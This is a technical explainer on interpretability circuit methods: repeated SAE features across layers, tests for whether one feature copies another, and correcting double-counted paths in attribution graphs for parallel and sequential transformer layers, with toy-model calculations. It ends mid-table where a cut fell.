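If a residual-stream feature only carries a sublayer feature forward, a circuit graph lists one quantity as two nodes. Researchers have used several methods to measure how often features repeat, and their results depend heavily on what they count as the same feature.

### One dictionary for every layer

One approach is to use the same dictionary of learned feature directions for every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual-stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They could then see at which layers a given feature was active. They mainly studied Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 64 features per dimension and keeping only the 32 strongest features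 for each vector.

They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, but on a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer. They measured the spread by calculating the variance of the layer number, weighted by the feature's activations. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 1 on one token and only at layer 5 on another, equally strongly. The variance is zero for each token, but 4 when the two are pooled. In their models, the average variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the variance for the same feature pooled over tokens. That pooled variance was itself large, at 54 to 88% of the variance across all features together. So a feature can be active at many layers across different tokens, but is usually active at only a few on any one token.

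The pooled share broadly rises with model size, which fits their finding that the residual streams of adjacent layers are more alike in larger models. But the proportion of layers at which a feature fired on more than 10,000 of 10 million tokens didn't rise with model size.

These results suggest that long chains of copies are uncommon on a single token, but the method could miss some. The SAE rescales every vector to the same variance, while the stream grows with depth. A contribution that stays in the stream unchanged therefore becomes a smaller part of the rescaled vector and may drop out of the 32 strongest features. The model might also represent the same information in different directions at different layers. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues applied a learned linear map that brings each layer's vectors closer to the final layer's. Features then spread over somewhat more layers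 on single tokens, but the pooled share fell to between 37 and 41%.

Their SAEs cover only the residual stream, so they can't show whether a residual-stream feature repeats a sublayer feature.

### Comparing directions

Circuit graphs like those of Marks and colleagues use a separate SAE at each location, so researchers have to match features across SAEs to find repeats. The method that takes the least compute uses only the SAEs' weights. It measures the cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions, which are the vectors the features add to the reconstruction. The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

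Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used this method on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per location. They took a residual-stream feature after a layer and found the most similar feature in the incoming stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They read the scores as follows, with cutoffs that vary by layer:

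| Similarity to incoming stream | Similarity to attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Already present, then changed by the sublayer |
| Low | High | Created by the sublayer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by similarity |

For example, a feature after layer 7 for particle-physics measurements had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and classification, and 0.3 to an earlier feature for dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added a new shade of meaning to an existing theme.

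Even two features with a cosine similarity of 0.82 are not copies of each other. If both directions have length one, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length 0.57. At a similarity of 0.7, a common cutoff, the perpendicular part is about as long as the parallel part. An MLP feature that passes the cutoff may therefore also push the stream in directions that the residual-stream feature doesn't cover.

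Two features with the same decoder direction can also activate on different tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that controls when it activates and a decoder vector that it writes. Even features that share both vectors can activate on different tokens if their thresholds differ. If the thresholds are 2 and 10, an input of 5 along the encoder vector activates only the feature with the lower threshold.

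In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) multiplied each decoder direction by its feature's threshold before comparing directions. In the example, the identical directions become vectors of length 2 and 10, so they no longer look the same. They matched residual-stream features one to one between layers of Gemma 2 and had a language model compare written descriptions of each pair. Including the thresholds improved the matches, but almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the proportion rose only after layer 10. They suspect that early features mix several meanings, which would make the descriptions hard to compare.

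Low similarity is also weak evidence that two features are different, because SAEs can divide the same information in different ways. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes SAEs that learn several features for colour instead of one, each active only when colour appears with an unrelated condition, such as a particular grammatical role. If the MLP's SAE has one colour feature and the residual stream's SAE has four, none of the four will fully match it.

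*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares two SAE designs trained at the same layer of a Qwen model and finds that, by a strict criterion, they share fewer than 1% of their features. Both SAEs describe the same vectors, so the difference can't come from the model. Any study that matches features across locations therefore needs a baseline for how well two SAEs match at the same location. For instance, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 2 to 3% of features in a model of single-cell gene activity match a feature in the adjacent layer. Without a same-layer baseline, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the model.

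### Comparing activations

Another method is to run the model on a large amount of text and see which features are active together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens. They called a feature "passed through" if its activation correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared there, and 80% did in the later layers.

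Some of the remaining features form long chains. A feature for panic and anxiety in the first layer has a close counterpart in each of the next five, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from layer to layer. A circuit that included the whole chain would list nearly the same quantity six times.

This can be consistent with the finding that most features are active at one layer per token. Balcells and colleagues let each layer have its own directions and use correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so their method can follow information that a single dictionary loses.

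They also found features that look like combinations of features from an earlier layer. One layer-2 feature responds to mentions of Estonia. Whenever it is active, two layer-1 features are almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Each layer-1 feature may also be active without the other, so its correlation with the Estonia feature can be low even if both are needed. A search for the single best match would miss this relation.

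Features can also be active together without one affecting the other, because both may respond to the same earlier information. When Balcells and colleagues removed features and measured the consequences, correlation only weakly predicted the size of the effect.

For each active residual-stream feature in Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found the best match by direction in the incoming stream, the attention output and the MLP output, then checked whether each match was active on the same token. The most common result was that none was active. This could be because the matching failed or because no single source produces the feature. After layer 18, more features had an active match only in the incoming stream, and fewer had one only in the MLP output. Attention matches were rare in Gemma but common in a Llama model, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained their Gemma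 attention SAEs well enough. A feature could also have different active sources on different tokens, so one token isn't enough to classify it.

### Removing the source

Laptev and colleagues tested whether one feature drives another by removing the source and checking what happened to the later feature. They did this for features at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing one source had a larger effect when it was the only active one, and in most cases they had to remove all the matched sources to switch the later feature off. Removing a feature from the incoming stream often switched off the matching attention or MLP feature as well, so the experiment measures a total effect.

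Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, isolated the MLP's contribution. They trained SAEs on the stream entering layer 8 of Pythia-160M, on that layer's MLP output, and on the stream leaving it. They looked for triples in which an incoming feature and an MLP feature together predicted an outgoing feature better than their separate effects would suggest. They then subtracted the MLP feature from the MLP output, added up the layer's output again, and recomputed the outgoing feature. Nothing else in the layer responds to the subtraction, so any change in the outgoing feature is a direct effect. They called the effect strong if the outgoing feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

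| | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 (top-ranked only) |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong triples with both similarities below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong triples with both similarities below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The similarities are between the outgoing feature and either the incoming feature or the MLP feature. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples with an MLP similarity of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, so a high similarity is fairly good evidence of influence. But these high-similarity triples made up only about 6% of the strong ones (2,254 of 38,125). Most of the strong influences in this sample therefore don't look like an MLP writing a feature that the residual-stream SAE then repeats. Such repeats may be more common in Gemma, where ranking triples by MLP similarity alone recovered 68.2% of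 the strong ones.

The 6% is a share of triples, so it doesn't estimate how many nodes in a circuit are copies. The same MLP feature and outgoing feature count again for every incoming feature that forms a triple with them, and the selection favours sources that work together. The Pythia result also comes from a single layer. Because SAE directions overlap, subtracting one feature can also disturb others, which may account for some of the measured effects.

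### Testing one pair

A researcher can combine these methods to check whether two particular nodes repeat each other. Let u be an MLP feature and t a residual-stream feature after the same layer. The encoder of t is linear before its threshold, so the input to that threshold splits exactly into a part from u and a part from everything else.

1. Take the inner product of u's decoder direction and t's encoder vector. This is the amount that one unit of u adds to t's input. If it is close to zero, u has no direct effect on t and the test ends.
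2. Collect many tokens on which either feature is active, including those on which only one is.
3. On each token, multiply u's activation by the number from step 1 to get the part from u. The rest of the input comes from other sources.
4. Recompute t without u, and then with u alone, keeping everything else at its average.

In this invented example, t has a threshold of 1, and we have already adjusted the inputs for the encoder's constant and the average of everything else. The value of t is 0 below the threshold and equal to its input above it.

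| Part from u | Part from other sources | t normally | t without u | t with u alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Copy |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Partial contribution |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | New combination |

Removing u switches t off in both the top and bottom rows, so we can't use removal alone to distinguish a copy from a new combination. Running u alone distinguishes them because it reproduces t only if t is a copy.

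We should call t a copy of u only if u alone reproduces t on nearly all the collected tokens. If t is often active while u is inactive, u is at most a partial contribution to t. If t is inactive when u is weakly active, the two have different thresholds, and we can still call t a copy as long as those weak activations don't affect the model's output.

Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a fixed threshold, and with these the researcher has to rerun the whole encoder in step 4. If u is an attention feature in a sequential layer, the researcher has to hold the MLP output fixed during the test. If the features are several layers apart, the researcher should test each step of the chain separately.

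### When to merge two nodes

Two nodes should be merged only if one is a copy of the other and both have the same effect on the output. Suppose removing u lowers the output measure by 0.3. If removing t also lowers it by 0.3, a single node with u's incoming arrows and t's outgoing arrows can replace both. If removing t lowers it by only 0.2, the graph needs both nodes because some of u's influence bypasses t, perhaps through the part of u's direction that t doesn't share or through a sublayer between them.

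If the MLP feature u supplies only part of the residual-stream feature t, the graph needs an arrow from u to t. Merging the two would credit the MLP with what the other sources supplied. If t is a new combination of several sources, merging would hide the step where those sources jointly activate it.

Testing features in pairs can also miss repetition when one SAE has split a feature into several. If four MLP features each account for t on a different quarter of its tokens, each is only a partial contribution, but together they are a copy of t. The researcher can run the same test on the sum of their contributions and, if the sum passes, merge t with the whole group.

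## How do circuit methods subtract the paths that run through sublayers?

Merging copies removes repeated nodes, but an arrow's score can still include the effect of a path that other arrows already represent. To score the skip connection alone, the researcher has to take the gradient between two successive residual-stream features and subtract the paths through the sublayers. Marks and colleagues published one rule for this in the 2024 version of their paper and another in the 2025 conference version. The two rules give the same result for models with parallel layers, such as Pythia, but not for models with sequential layers.

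### Subtracting products of derivatives

Let u be the upstream node of an arrow, d the downstream node, and y the output measure. G(d,u) is the total derivative of d with respect to u, which covers every path between them. The 2024 rule scores an arrow between a residual-stream node and a sublayer node directly:

score(u→d) = G(y,d) · G(d,u) · (u′ − u)

Here u′ is the value of u on the other input, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". Read from right to left, the formula takes the change in u and converts it into a change in d, and then into a change in y. If a node is a vector, as an error term is, the derivatives form a table called a Jacobian, but the formula stays the same.

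For an arrow between successive residual-stream nodes, Marks and colleagues subtract the influence that passes through each node k in between:

score(u→d) = G(y,d) · [G(d,u) − Σ G(d,k)·G(k,u)] · (u′ − u)

The sum is over all intermediate nodes k. Each term is the rate at which u affects k multiplied by the rate at which k affects d.

We can try this on a parallel version of the toy layer, in which the MLP reads only the incoming stream and p = 0.4·r0. The total derivative of r1 with respect to r0 is then 1.9. The path through attention contributes 1 × 0.5 and the path through the MLP contributes 1 × 0.4, so the bracket is

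1.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1

This is correct because the skip connection carries r0 forward unchanged. The subtraction works in any parallel layer because a path from one residual-stream node to the next either bypasses both sublayers or passes through exactly one. Replacing the toy layer's single numbers with thousands of features adds paths, but each path still has at most one intermediate node.

### Sequential layers lose too much

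In the original toy layer, the MLP also reads the attention output. The total derivative from r0 to r1 is 2.1. The product through attention is now 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, because changing a also changes p. The product through the MLP is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, because r0 affects p both directly and through a. The bracket becomes

2.1 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8

The correct answer is still 1. Both products include the path that runs through attention and then through the MLP, so the formula subtracts it twice.

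| Path | Contribution | Times subtracted | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0→r1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r0→a→r1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| r0→p→r1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| r0→a→p→r1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2.1 | | 0.8 |

The formula subtracts a path once for every intermediate node on it, so it would fail across two layers even in a parallel model. With two copies of the parallel toy layer and a node for the stream between them, the direct derivative from the first residual-stream node to the last is 0, but the formula gives −3.42. Some paths pass through three intermediate nodes, so the formula subtracts them three times. Marks and colleagues avoid this by applying the subtraction only to successive residual-stream nodes.

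In a sequential model, the mistake could create a false arrow as well as weaken a real one. Suppose a residual-stream feature affects an attention feature, which affects an MLP feature, which affects a residual-stream feature after the layer. If this is the only route and its total derivative is 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3. The graph then has an arrow between two residual-stream features that aren't directly connected, and the arrow's sign is the opposite of the real influence. The method keeps arrows based on the absolute value of their scores, so the threshold wouldn't reliably remove this one.

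To check whether an implementation handles sequential layers correctly, a researcher can look for direct arrows between residual-stream nodes at different token positions. Such arrows are errors, because only attention moves information between positions. Any influence of a residual-stream node at position 2 on one at position 5 passes through an attention output, and in a sequential model some of it may continue through the MLP at position 5. The formula subtracts that part twice, which produces a false direct arrow.

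There is also a simple algebraic repair. Every indirect path has exactly one last intermediate node, so we can sort the paths by that node and subtract each group once. To do this, we replace G(d,k) with the direct derivative of d with respect to k. In the sequential toy layer, the direct derivatives of r1 with respect to a and p are both 1, so the subtraction becomes

2.1 − 1×0.5 − 1×0.6 = 1

### Holding the intermediate nodes fixed

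The conference version drops the subtraction. Marks and colleagues instead define an arrow's score as the effect on y of setting d to the value it would have if u took its value from the other input while every intermediate node kept its value from the current input.

This is close to what epidemiologists and statisticians call a controlled direct effect. *Optimal Adjustment Sets for Nonparametric Estimation of Weighted Controlled Direct Effect* (2025) defines it as the effect of an exposure when an intervention sets the mediator, the variable between exposure and outcome, to a fixed level. In a circuit, u is the exposure, the intermediate nodes are the mediators, and each mediator is fixed at its value on the current input.

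To estimate the score without running a separate experiment for each arrow, the researchers again use gradients:

score(u→d) = G(y,d) · D(d,u) · (u′ − u)

D(d,u) is the derivative of d with respect to u when all the intermediate nodes are held constant. In practice, a stop-gradient on each of these nodes makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. In the sequential toy layer, holding a at 0.5 and p at 0.6 makes r1 equal to r0 + 1.1, so the derivative is 1. The rule needs no special cases for different layer designs, so it also covers the circuits that the conference version adds for Gemma-2-2B, which has sequential layers.

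The table compares the two rules on the sequential toy layer. Each score is the drop in y from replacing the upstream value with zero.

| Arrow | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| r0→a | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| r0→p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| r0→r1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| a→p | no arrow | 0.2 |
| a→r1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| p→r1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 2024 rule has no arrow from attention to the MLP because the two run in parallel in Pythia. It also scores the arrows into and out of sublayers without correction, so in a sequential layer r0→p and a→r1 each include the 0.2 that passes from attention to the MLP.

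Adding up the scores wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because under both rules the arrows into r1 add up to 2.1, the arrows into p add up to 0.6, and the arrows out of r0 add up to 2.1. The 2024 scores also meet Wang and colleagues' requirement for credit on edges, that the arrows crossing any cut add up to the whole change in the output. The excess on r0→p and a→r1 exactly offsets the shortfall on r0→r1 and the missing arrow. The error does show up if we clamp a and p and lower r0 from 1 to 0, because r1 then falls by 1, not by 0.8.

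We can also check the direct derivative D(d,u) between two successive residual-stream features, u and d. If d is active, D(d,u) should equal the inner product of u's decoder direction and d's encoder vector, the same inner product that helps test whether one feature copies another. Any other result points to a mistake in the calculation.

When their texts don't follow a common template, Marks and colleagues sum each feature's scores over all token positions before averaging over examples. This doesn't count a chain of effects twice, because a feature's activations at different positions come from the same place in the network and none of them affects another. The scores of individual arrows between positions can't be recovered from the sum, though, so a researcher who wants to look for impossible arrows should do so before summing.

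### Which nodes should stay fixed?

A researcher usually discards most nodes before drawing the arrows, so "every intermediate node" could mean all the original nodes or only the remaining ones. Suppose the researcher removes the MLP in the parallel toy layer because it falls below the threshold. If the researcher still holds the MLP fixed when scoring r0→r1, the derivative is 1, and no arrow represents the 0.4 that went through the MLP. If the researcher holds only the remaining nodes fixed, the derivative is 1.4, and the arrow represents both the skip connection and the MLP.

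Either choice is defensible, since a direct effect is always relative to a set of nodes. But if researchers hold only the remaining nodes fixed, an arrow between two residual-stream features may stand for a computation by a sublayer feature that just missed the threshold. Researchers should therefore state which nodes they held fixed when a graph includes residual-stream arrows.

### A replication in GPT-2 Small

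David Udell encountered the sequential problem when he and his colleagues replicated the 2024 method in GPT-2 Small, whose layers are sequential. As he describes in a LessWrong post, they scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's prediction loss. They kept the features with the largest scores at each sublayer, calculated the arrows between them, and then corrected for double counting.

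In the toy model's notation, his list of corrections is:

| Arrow | Paths to subtract |
|---|---|
| r0→a, a→p, p→r1 | none |
| r0→p | r0→a→p |
| a→r1 | a→p→r1 |
| r0→r1 | r0→a→r1, r0→p→r1, r0→a→p→r1 |

The list includes an arrow from attention to the MLP, and it names the path through both sublayers separately. It gives the right answer if every step along a path uses a direct derivative. We can get these by correcting the shorter arrows first. The derivative for r0→p is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the one for a→r1 is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. For r0→r1 we then have

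2.1 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1

Using the uncorrected derivatives instead would give 2.1 − 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is even further from the true value than the 0.8 from the original formula, because it subtracts the path through both sublayers three times.

Correct arithmetic didn't make the circuits reliably informative. Udell judged that the highest-scoring feature explained the model's next token for only two of the five prompts he examined. After "Copyright (C", where GPT-2 Small gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 82%, the top feature promoted closing parentheses along with forms of "be". After "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". But after "Make America Great", the top feature promoted capitalised transition words, although the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%.

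He then traced the two successful features back to the features that most strongly affected them. Most of these had no clear meaning. One, which promoted casual exclamations, appeared upstream of both the parenthesis feature and the question feature. A source shared by two such different predictions probably reflects something general about the model's activity rather than a reason for either prediction.

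Udell concludes that SAEs trained separately at each place can't be combined into circuits that fully explain a prediction. Five prompts are too few to support so general a claim, and his standard is demanding. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, which partly explains the prediction of "Jordan" even if it doesn't pick out the right surname. The model was also unsure in some cases, giving "question" a probability of only 6%. Udell also found that removing features with a clear meaning usually changed the predictions in sensible ways. His results are still a useful warning that an arrow can have the right strength even when nobody can interpret the two features it connects.

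### Why feature gradients can disappear

Features and error terms also form a total with parts, and a careless program can cancel a feature's whole effect.

Suppose the original vector is a single number, 10. The features reconstruct 8 of it, so the error is 2, and one of the features contributes 3. If we set that feature to zero, the reconstruction falls to 5. If the program then recomputes the error, it gets 10 − 5 = 5, so the reconstruction and error still sum to 10 and nothing downstream changes. The gradients cancel too. Any change in a feature's contribution to the reconstruction produces an equal and opposite change in the error, so the gradient of y with respect to every feature is zero.

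Marks and colleagues solve this with a stop-gradient on the error, which keeps the error at 2 when the feature changes. Removing the feature then lowers the total from 10 to 7, which affects the later layers. In the terms used for the cholesterol model, the stop-gradient fixes the error, whereas the naive program fixes the total and lets the error make up the difference.

The stop-gradient can make the estimated effects of nodes further upstream too small. Suppose an earlier node raises the vector by 1, of which 0.8 shows up in the features and 0.2 in the error. The real model passes on the full 1, but a backward pass that treats the error as constant counts only 0.8. This shortfall can build up over several layers. A pass-through gradient corrects it by copying the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it, so that earlier nodes get the same gradients as in the original model.

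They also describe a way to get the feature gradients without either device. The researcher runs the unmodified model and calculates the gradient of y with respect to the whole vector. A feature's gradient is the inner product of this gradient and the feature's direction, and the error's gradient is this gradient itself. They don't use this method, but it follows from the chain rule and can be used to check their code.

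To isolate a direct arrow, we also have to hold each sublayer's error term fixed along with all its features, because the sublayer's influence can pass through either. In the parallel toy layer, suppose the MLP's features capture 0.3·r0 of its output and the error contains the other 0.1·r0. If we hold a and the MLP's features fixed but let the error change, the derivative of r1 with respect to r0 is 1.1 instead of 1.

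When d is an error term, which is a vector, Marks and colleagues need only two backward passes. The first finds how strongly y depends on each coordinate of the error. They then treat these numbers as fixed weights, add up the weighted coordinates, and use the second pass to find the gradient of that sum. Calculating the derivative of each coordinate separately would take one backward pass per coordinate.

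### Replacing the gradient with an experiment

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but replacing a feature's value can be a large change. A researcher can measure a direct effect exactly by running the experiment that the 2025 rule approximates. This experiment is a form of path patching, which changes a value along one path and leaves it alone everywhere else.

For the arrow from r0 to r1 in the sequential toy layer, the researcher:

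1. runs the model normally and saves a = 0.5 and p = 0.6;
2. recomputes r1 with r0 set to 0 and the saved values of a and p, which gives 1.1;
3. passes this r1 to the rest of the model and records y, which falls from 2.1 to 1.1.

The same method can isolate a longer path. To measure r0→a→p→r1, the researcher sets r0 to 0 only where attention reads it, which makes a equal to 0. Only the MLP receives this new a, so p becomes 0.4 × (1 + 0) = 0.4. The final addition uses the new p with the original r0 and a, giving 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. The output has fallen by 0.2, which is this path's contribution.

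The experiment and the gradient agree here because the toy model is linear. They can disagree when a feature has a threshold. Suppose a residual-stream feature d equals its input when that input is above 1, and is zero otherwise. On the current text, the skip connection contributes 0.6 and the MLP contributes 0.7, so d is 1.3. Based on the gradient, removing the skip connection's contribution should lower d by 0.6. But removing it reduces the input to 0.7, which is below the threshold, so d drops by 1.3, to zero.

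The opposite case causes more trouble for circuits built from pairs of sentences. A feature for plural subjects might be off for "The teacher" and on for "The teachers". Both versions of the rule calculate the derivative of d on the current input, where the feature is off and small changes don't affect it, so the derivative is zero. The formulas therefore give every arrow into this feature a score of zero, even though the feature itself may score highly. The exact experiment avoids this problem because it recomputes the feature with the upstream value from the other sentence.

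The exact effect still depends on the value at which the researcher holds the intermediate nodes. In the threshold example, suppose we hold the MLP's contribution at 1.5 instead of 0.7. Removing the skip connection's contribution then lowers d from 2.1 to 1.5, a drop of 0.6 instead of 1.3. Controlled direct effects depend on the held value in this way whenever the causes interact. The dependence arises for individual features but not for whole vectors at r1, because the layer just adds those.

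When causes interact, their direct effects can also fail to sum to the feature's activation. With the original contributions of 0.6 and 0.7, removing either one switches d off, so each has a direct effect equal to d's full activation of 1.3, and the two effects total 2.6. Subtracting paths cannot correct this total, because the two effects share no path.

Even a circuit of 100 nodes has up to 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair takes a separate run on every example. A researcher could instead use the 2025 rule to find candidate arrows and test only those, much as Kramár and colleagues do for nodes. But some real arrows into inactive features get a gradient score of zero, so the researcher should also test the important features that seem to have no causes.

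### Arrows between pieces of the weights

The nodes of a circuit can be parts of the model's weights instead of features of activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. The skip connection has no weights, so it has no subcomponents and there is no arrow r0→r1 to correct.

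A subcomponent in layer 1 can affect layer 3 directly through the residual stream, or indirectly by changing what layer 2 writes. An arrow from layer 1 to layer 3 represents a direct effect only if the calculation leaves out the path through layer 2's subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared some of their attributions with the results of removing subcomponents. Given "< u , v", their model predicted a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. The two largest direct attributions to this prediction came from an MLP subcomponent in layer 3 and another in layer 2. Removing the layer 3 subcomponent lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the layer 2 subcomponent lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

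The experiment confirms that both subcomponents matter. Removing them separately lowered the probability by 0.389 and 0.304, which adds up to 0.693, more than the original probability. Removing both lowered it by 0.501. Part of the excess may come from a path that leads from the layer 2 subcomponent to the layer 3 one, and part from the nonlinear step that turns the model's scores into probabilities. The removals can't separate the two explanations, because everything downstream can change after each removal. Holding the layer 3 subcomponent's activity fixed while removing the layer 2 one would show how much of the effect bypasses the layer 3 subcomponent.

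The arrows also helped the researchers work out the order of the computation. Two query subcomponents in layer 2, which help determine where attention looks, received strong attributions from attention outputs in layer 1. The researchers took this as evidence that the layers partly work in series, with layer 1 bringing information about the opening bracket that layer 2 then uses to search for it again. Removing layer 1's attention outputs at the last position reduced the probability to 0.015, and removing layer 2's reduced it to 0.02. Both drops would also fit two parallel contributions that are each necessary, so it is the arrows between the layers that favour a series.

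One attention subcomponent in layer 3 had very large attributions to many later nodes, and removing it nearly destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because it sets the typical size of the activations, not because it does anything specific to brackets. When they removed all the other attention outputs in that layer, the probability fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. A strong direct effect can therefore come from a node that the model needs for almost any prediction.

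Their pruned graphs show that the nodes a researcher leaves out can still have a lot of influence. For the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown", one graph had 150 subcomponents and a smaller one had six. The six reproduced the prediction when the researchers switched off the rest. But when the researchers partially removed the rest in the way that did the most damage, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Correct arrows among the six would therefore describe a pathway that can produce the answer, but would leave out the other subcomponents that suppress competing answers.

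## Does it help to leave one kind of node out?

Marks and colleagues have to correct their graphs because an arrow between two residual-stream nodes can include paths that run through sublayer nodes. Several other groups avoid such arrows by using only one kind of node.

In the sequential toy model, we can remove r1 and write y = r0 + a + p. The arrows into y from r0, a and p then carry 1, 0.5 and 0.6, the three terms of this sum. Or we can remove a and p, leaving the chain r0→r1→y. The total derivative of 2.1 is then the right label for r0→r1.

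Leaving out either kind of node doesn't make the total effects sum to y, because the graph still contains causes together with their effects. Without r1, for example, the total effects of r0, a and p sum to 3.4, but y is 2.1.

### Unrolling the stream into components

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual component graph, in which the residual stream appears only as arrows between attention heads and MLPs. When a component f reads a sum x + z, the graph has one arrow from x to f and another from z to f.

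In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a head receives arrows from the embedding and from every component in earlier layers. An MLP receives arrows from the same sources and from the 12 heads in its own layer. A head uses the stream to form a query, a key and a value. If we count these three inputs separately, the graph has 32,491 possible arrows, which fits the circuit sizes and percentages that Chen and colleagues report.

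A graph without totals can still have several equally good circuits. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits for a standard task in which the model must name the recipient of something. After "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", the answer should be "Ann". They found one circuit with 1,158 arrows, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those arrows and found another with 1,289. Each circuit alone chose the right name every time, and removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to chance. The two circuits shared only 96 arrows, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share.

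This test is lenient because a circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if neither probability is close to the original model's. It still shows that correct arrows don't determine a unique circuit.

### Transcoders

When the nodes are features instead of whole components, MLPs cause a difficulty. An MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the strength of the connection between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it changes from text to text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that switches on a later feature. We can't tell from an experiment on one text whether English surnames would switch it on too.

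Their solution is a transcoder, a network that takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sparse sum of feature directions. An SAE, by contrast, reconstructs the same vector that it receives. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector that reads the MLP's input and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. The direct contribution of one feature to a later feature at the same token position is

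contribution = source's activation × (source's decoder vector · target's encoder vector)

The source's activation depends on the text, but the inner product in brackets doesn't. If the inner product is 0.3, an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 to the target's input and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. We can therefore compute the possible connections from the weights without running the model, although we still need to run it on texts to see which ones matter in practice.

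Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also predicted text at least as well with transcoders as with SAEs for a given number of active features.

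*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the word embedding and attention outputs. With the attention pattern (the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others) held fixed, every arrow is linear, and a feature's input is the sum of the contributions from the arrows into it.

The paper's circuit for square brackets shows how this addition works. In GPT-2 Small, a feature in the second layer's attention output is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature from the first MLP accounted for about 104% of the attention feature's activation at one token inside the brackets and 314% at a token that followed a nested closing bracket. Closing-bracket features make negative contributions that bring the sum back down, so a single share can exceed 100% without double counting.

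The paper also proves that a node's activation equals the sum of the attributions of all the graph's starting nodes. The toy model has only one starting node, r0, with an attribution of 2.1. In GPT-2, the starting nodes are the word-embedding features, a vector for the token's position and the errors. We can add their attributions because none is downstream of another.

Pruning can make this addition wrong if the scores still include paths through deleted nodes. Suppose we apply a threshold of 0.65 to the toy graph without r1. The usual method calculates all the scores first, then deletes p, which scores 0.6, and keeps a, which scores 0.7. But 0.2 of a's score came through p, which has been deleted. The paper's method deletes weak nodes during the backward pass, so it deletes p before it reaches a. It then gives a a score of 0.5 and deletes it too. On 20 sentences from the name task, circuits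 pruned this way recovered more of the model's output than circuits of the same size pruned after the backward pass.

### Attribution graphs

Single-layer transcoders can still produce long chains of nearly identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders to shorten these chains. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For instance, the reconstructed MLP output at layer 5 is the sum of contributions from active features in layers 1 to 5.

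The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and possible next tokens. The residual stream and attention outputs are not nodes. The researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors, so everything between one MLP feature and the next is linear.

The toy model's attention output is a fixed fraction of r0, so we can use the model to check the graph for double counting. We treat the MLP output p as a feature that needs no threshold. The graph has nodes only for r0, p and y.

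| Path from r0 to y | Contribution | Arrows that represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 1 | r0→y |
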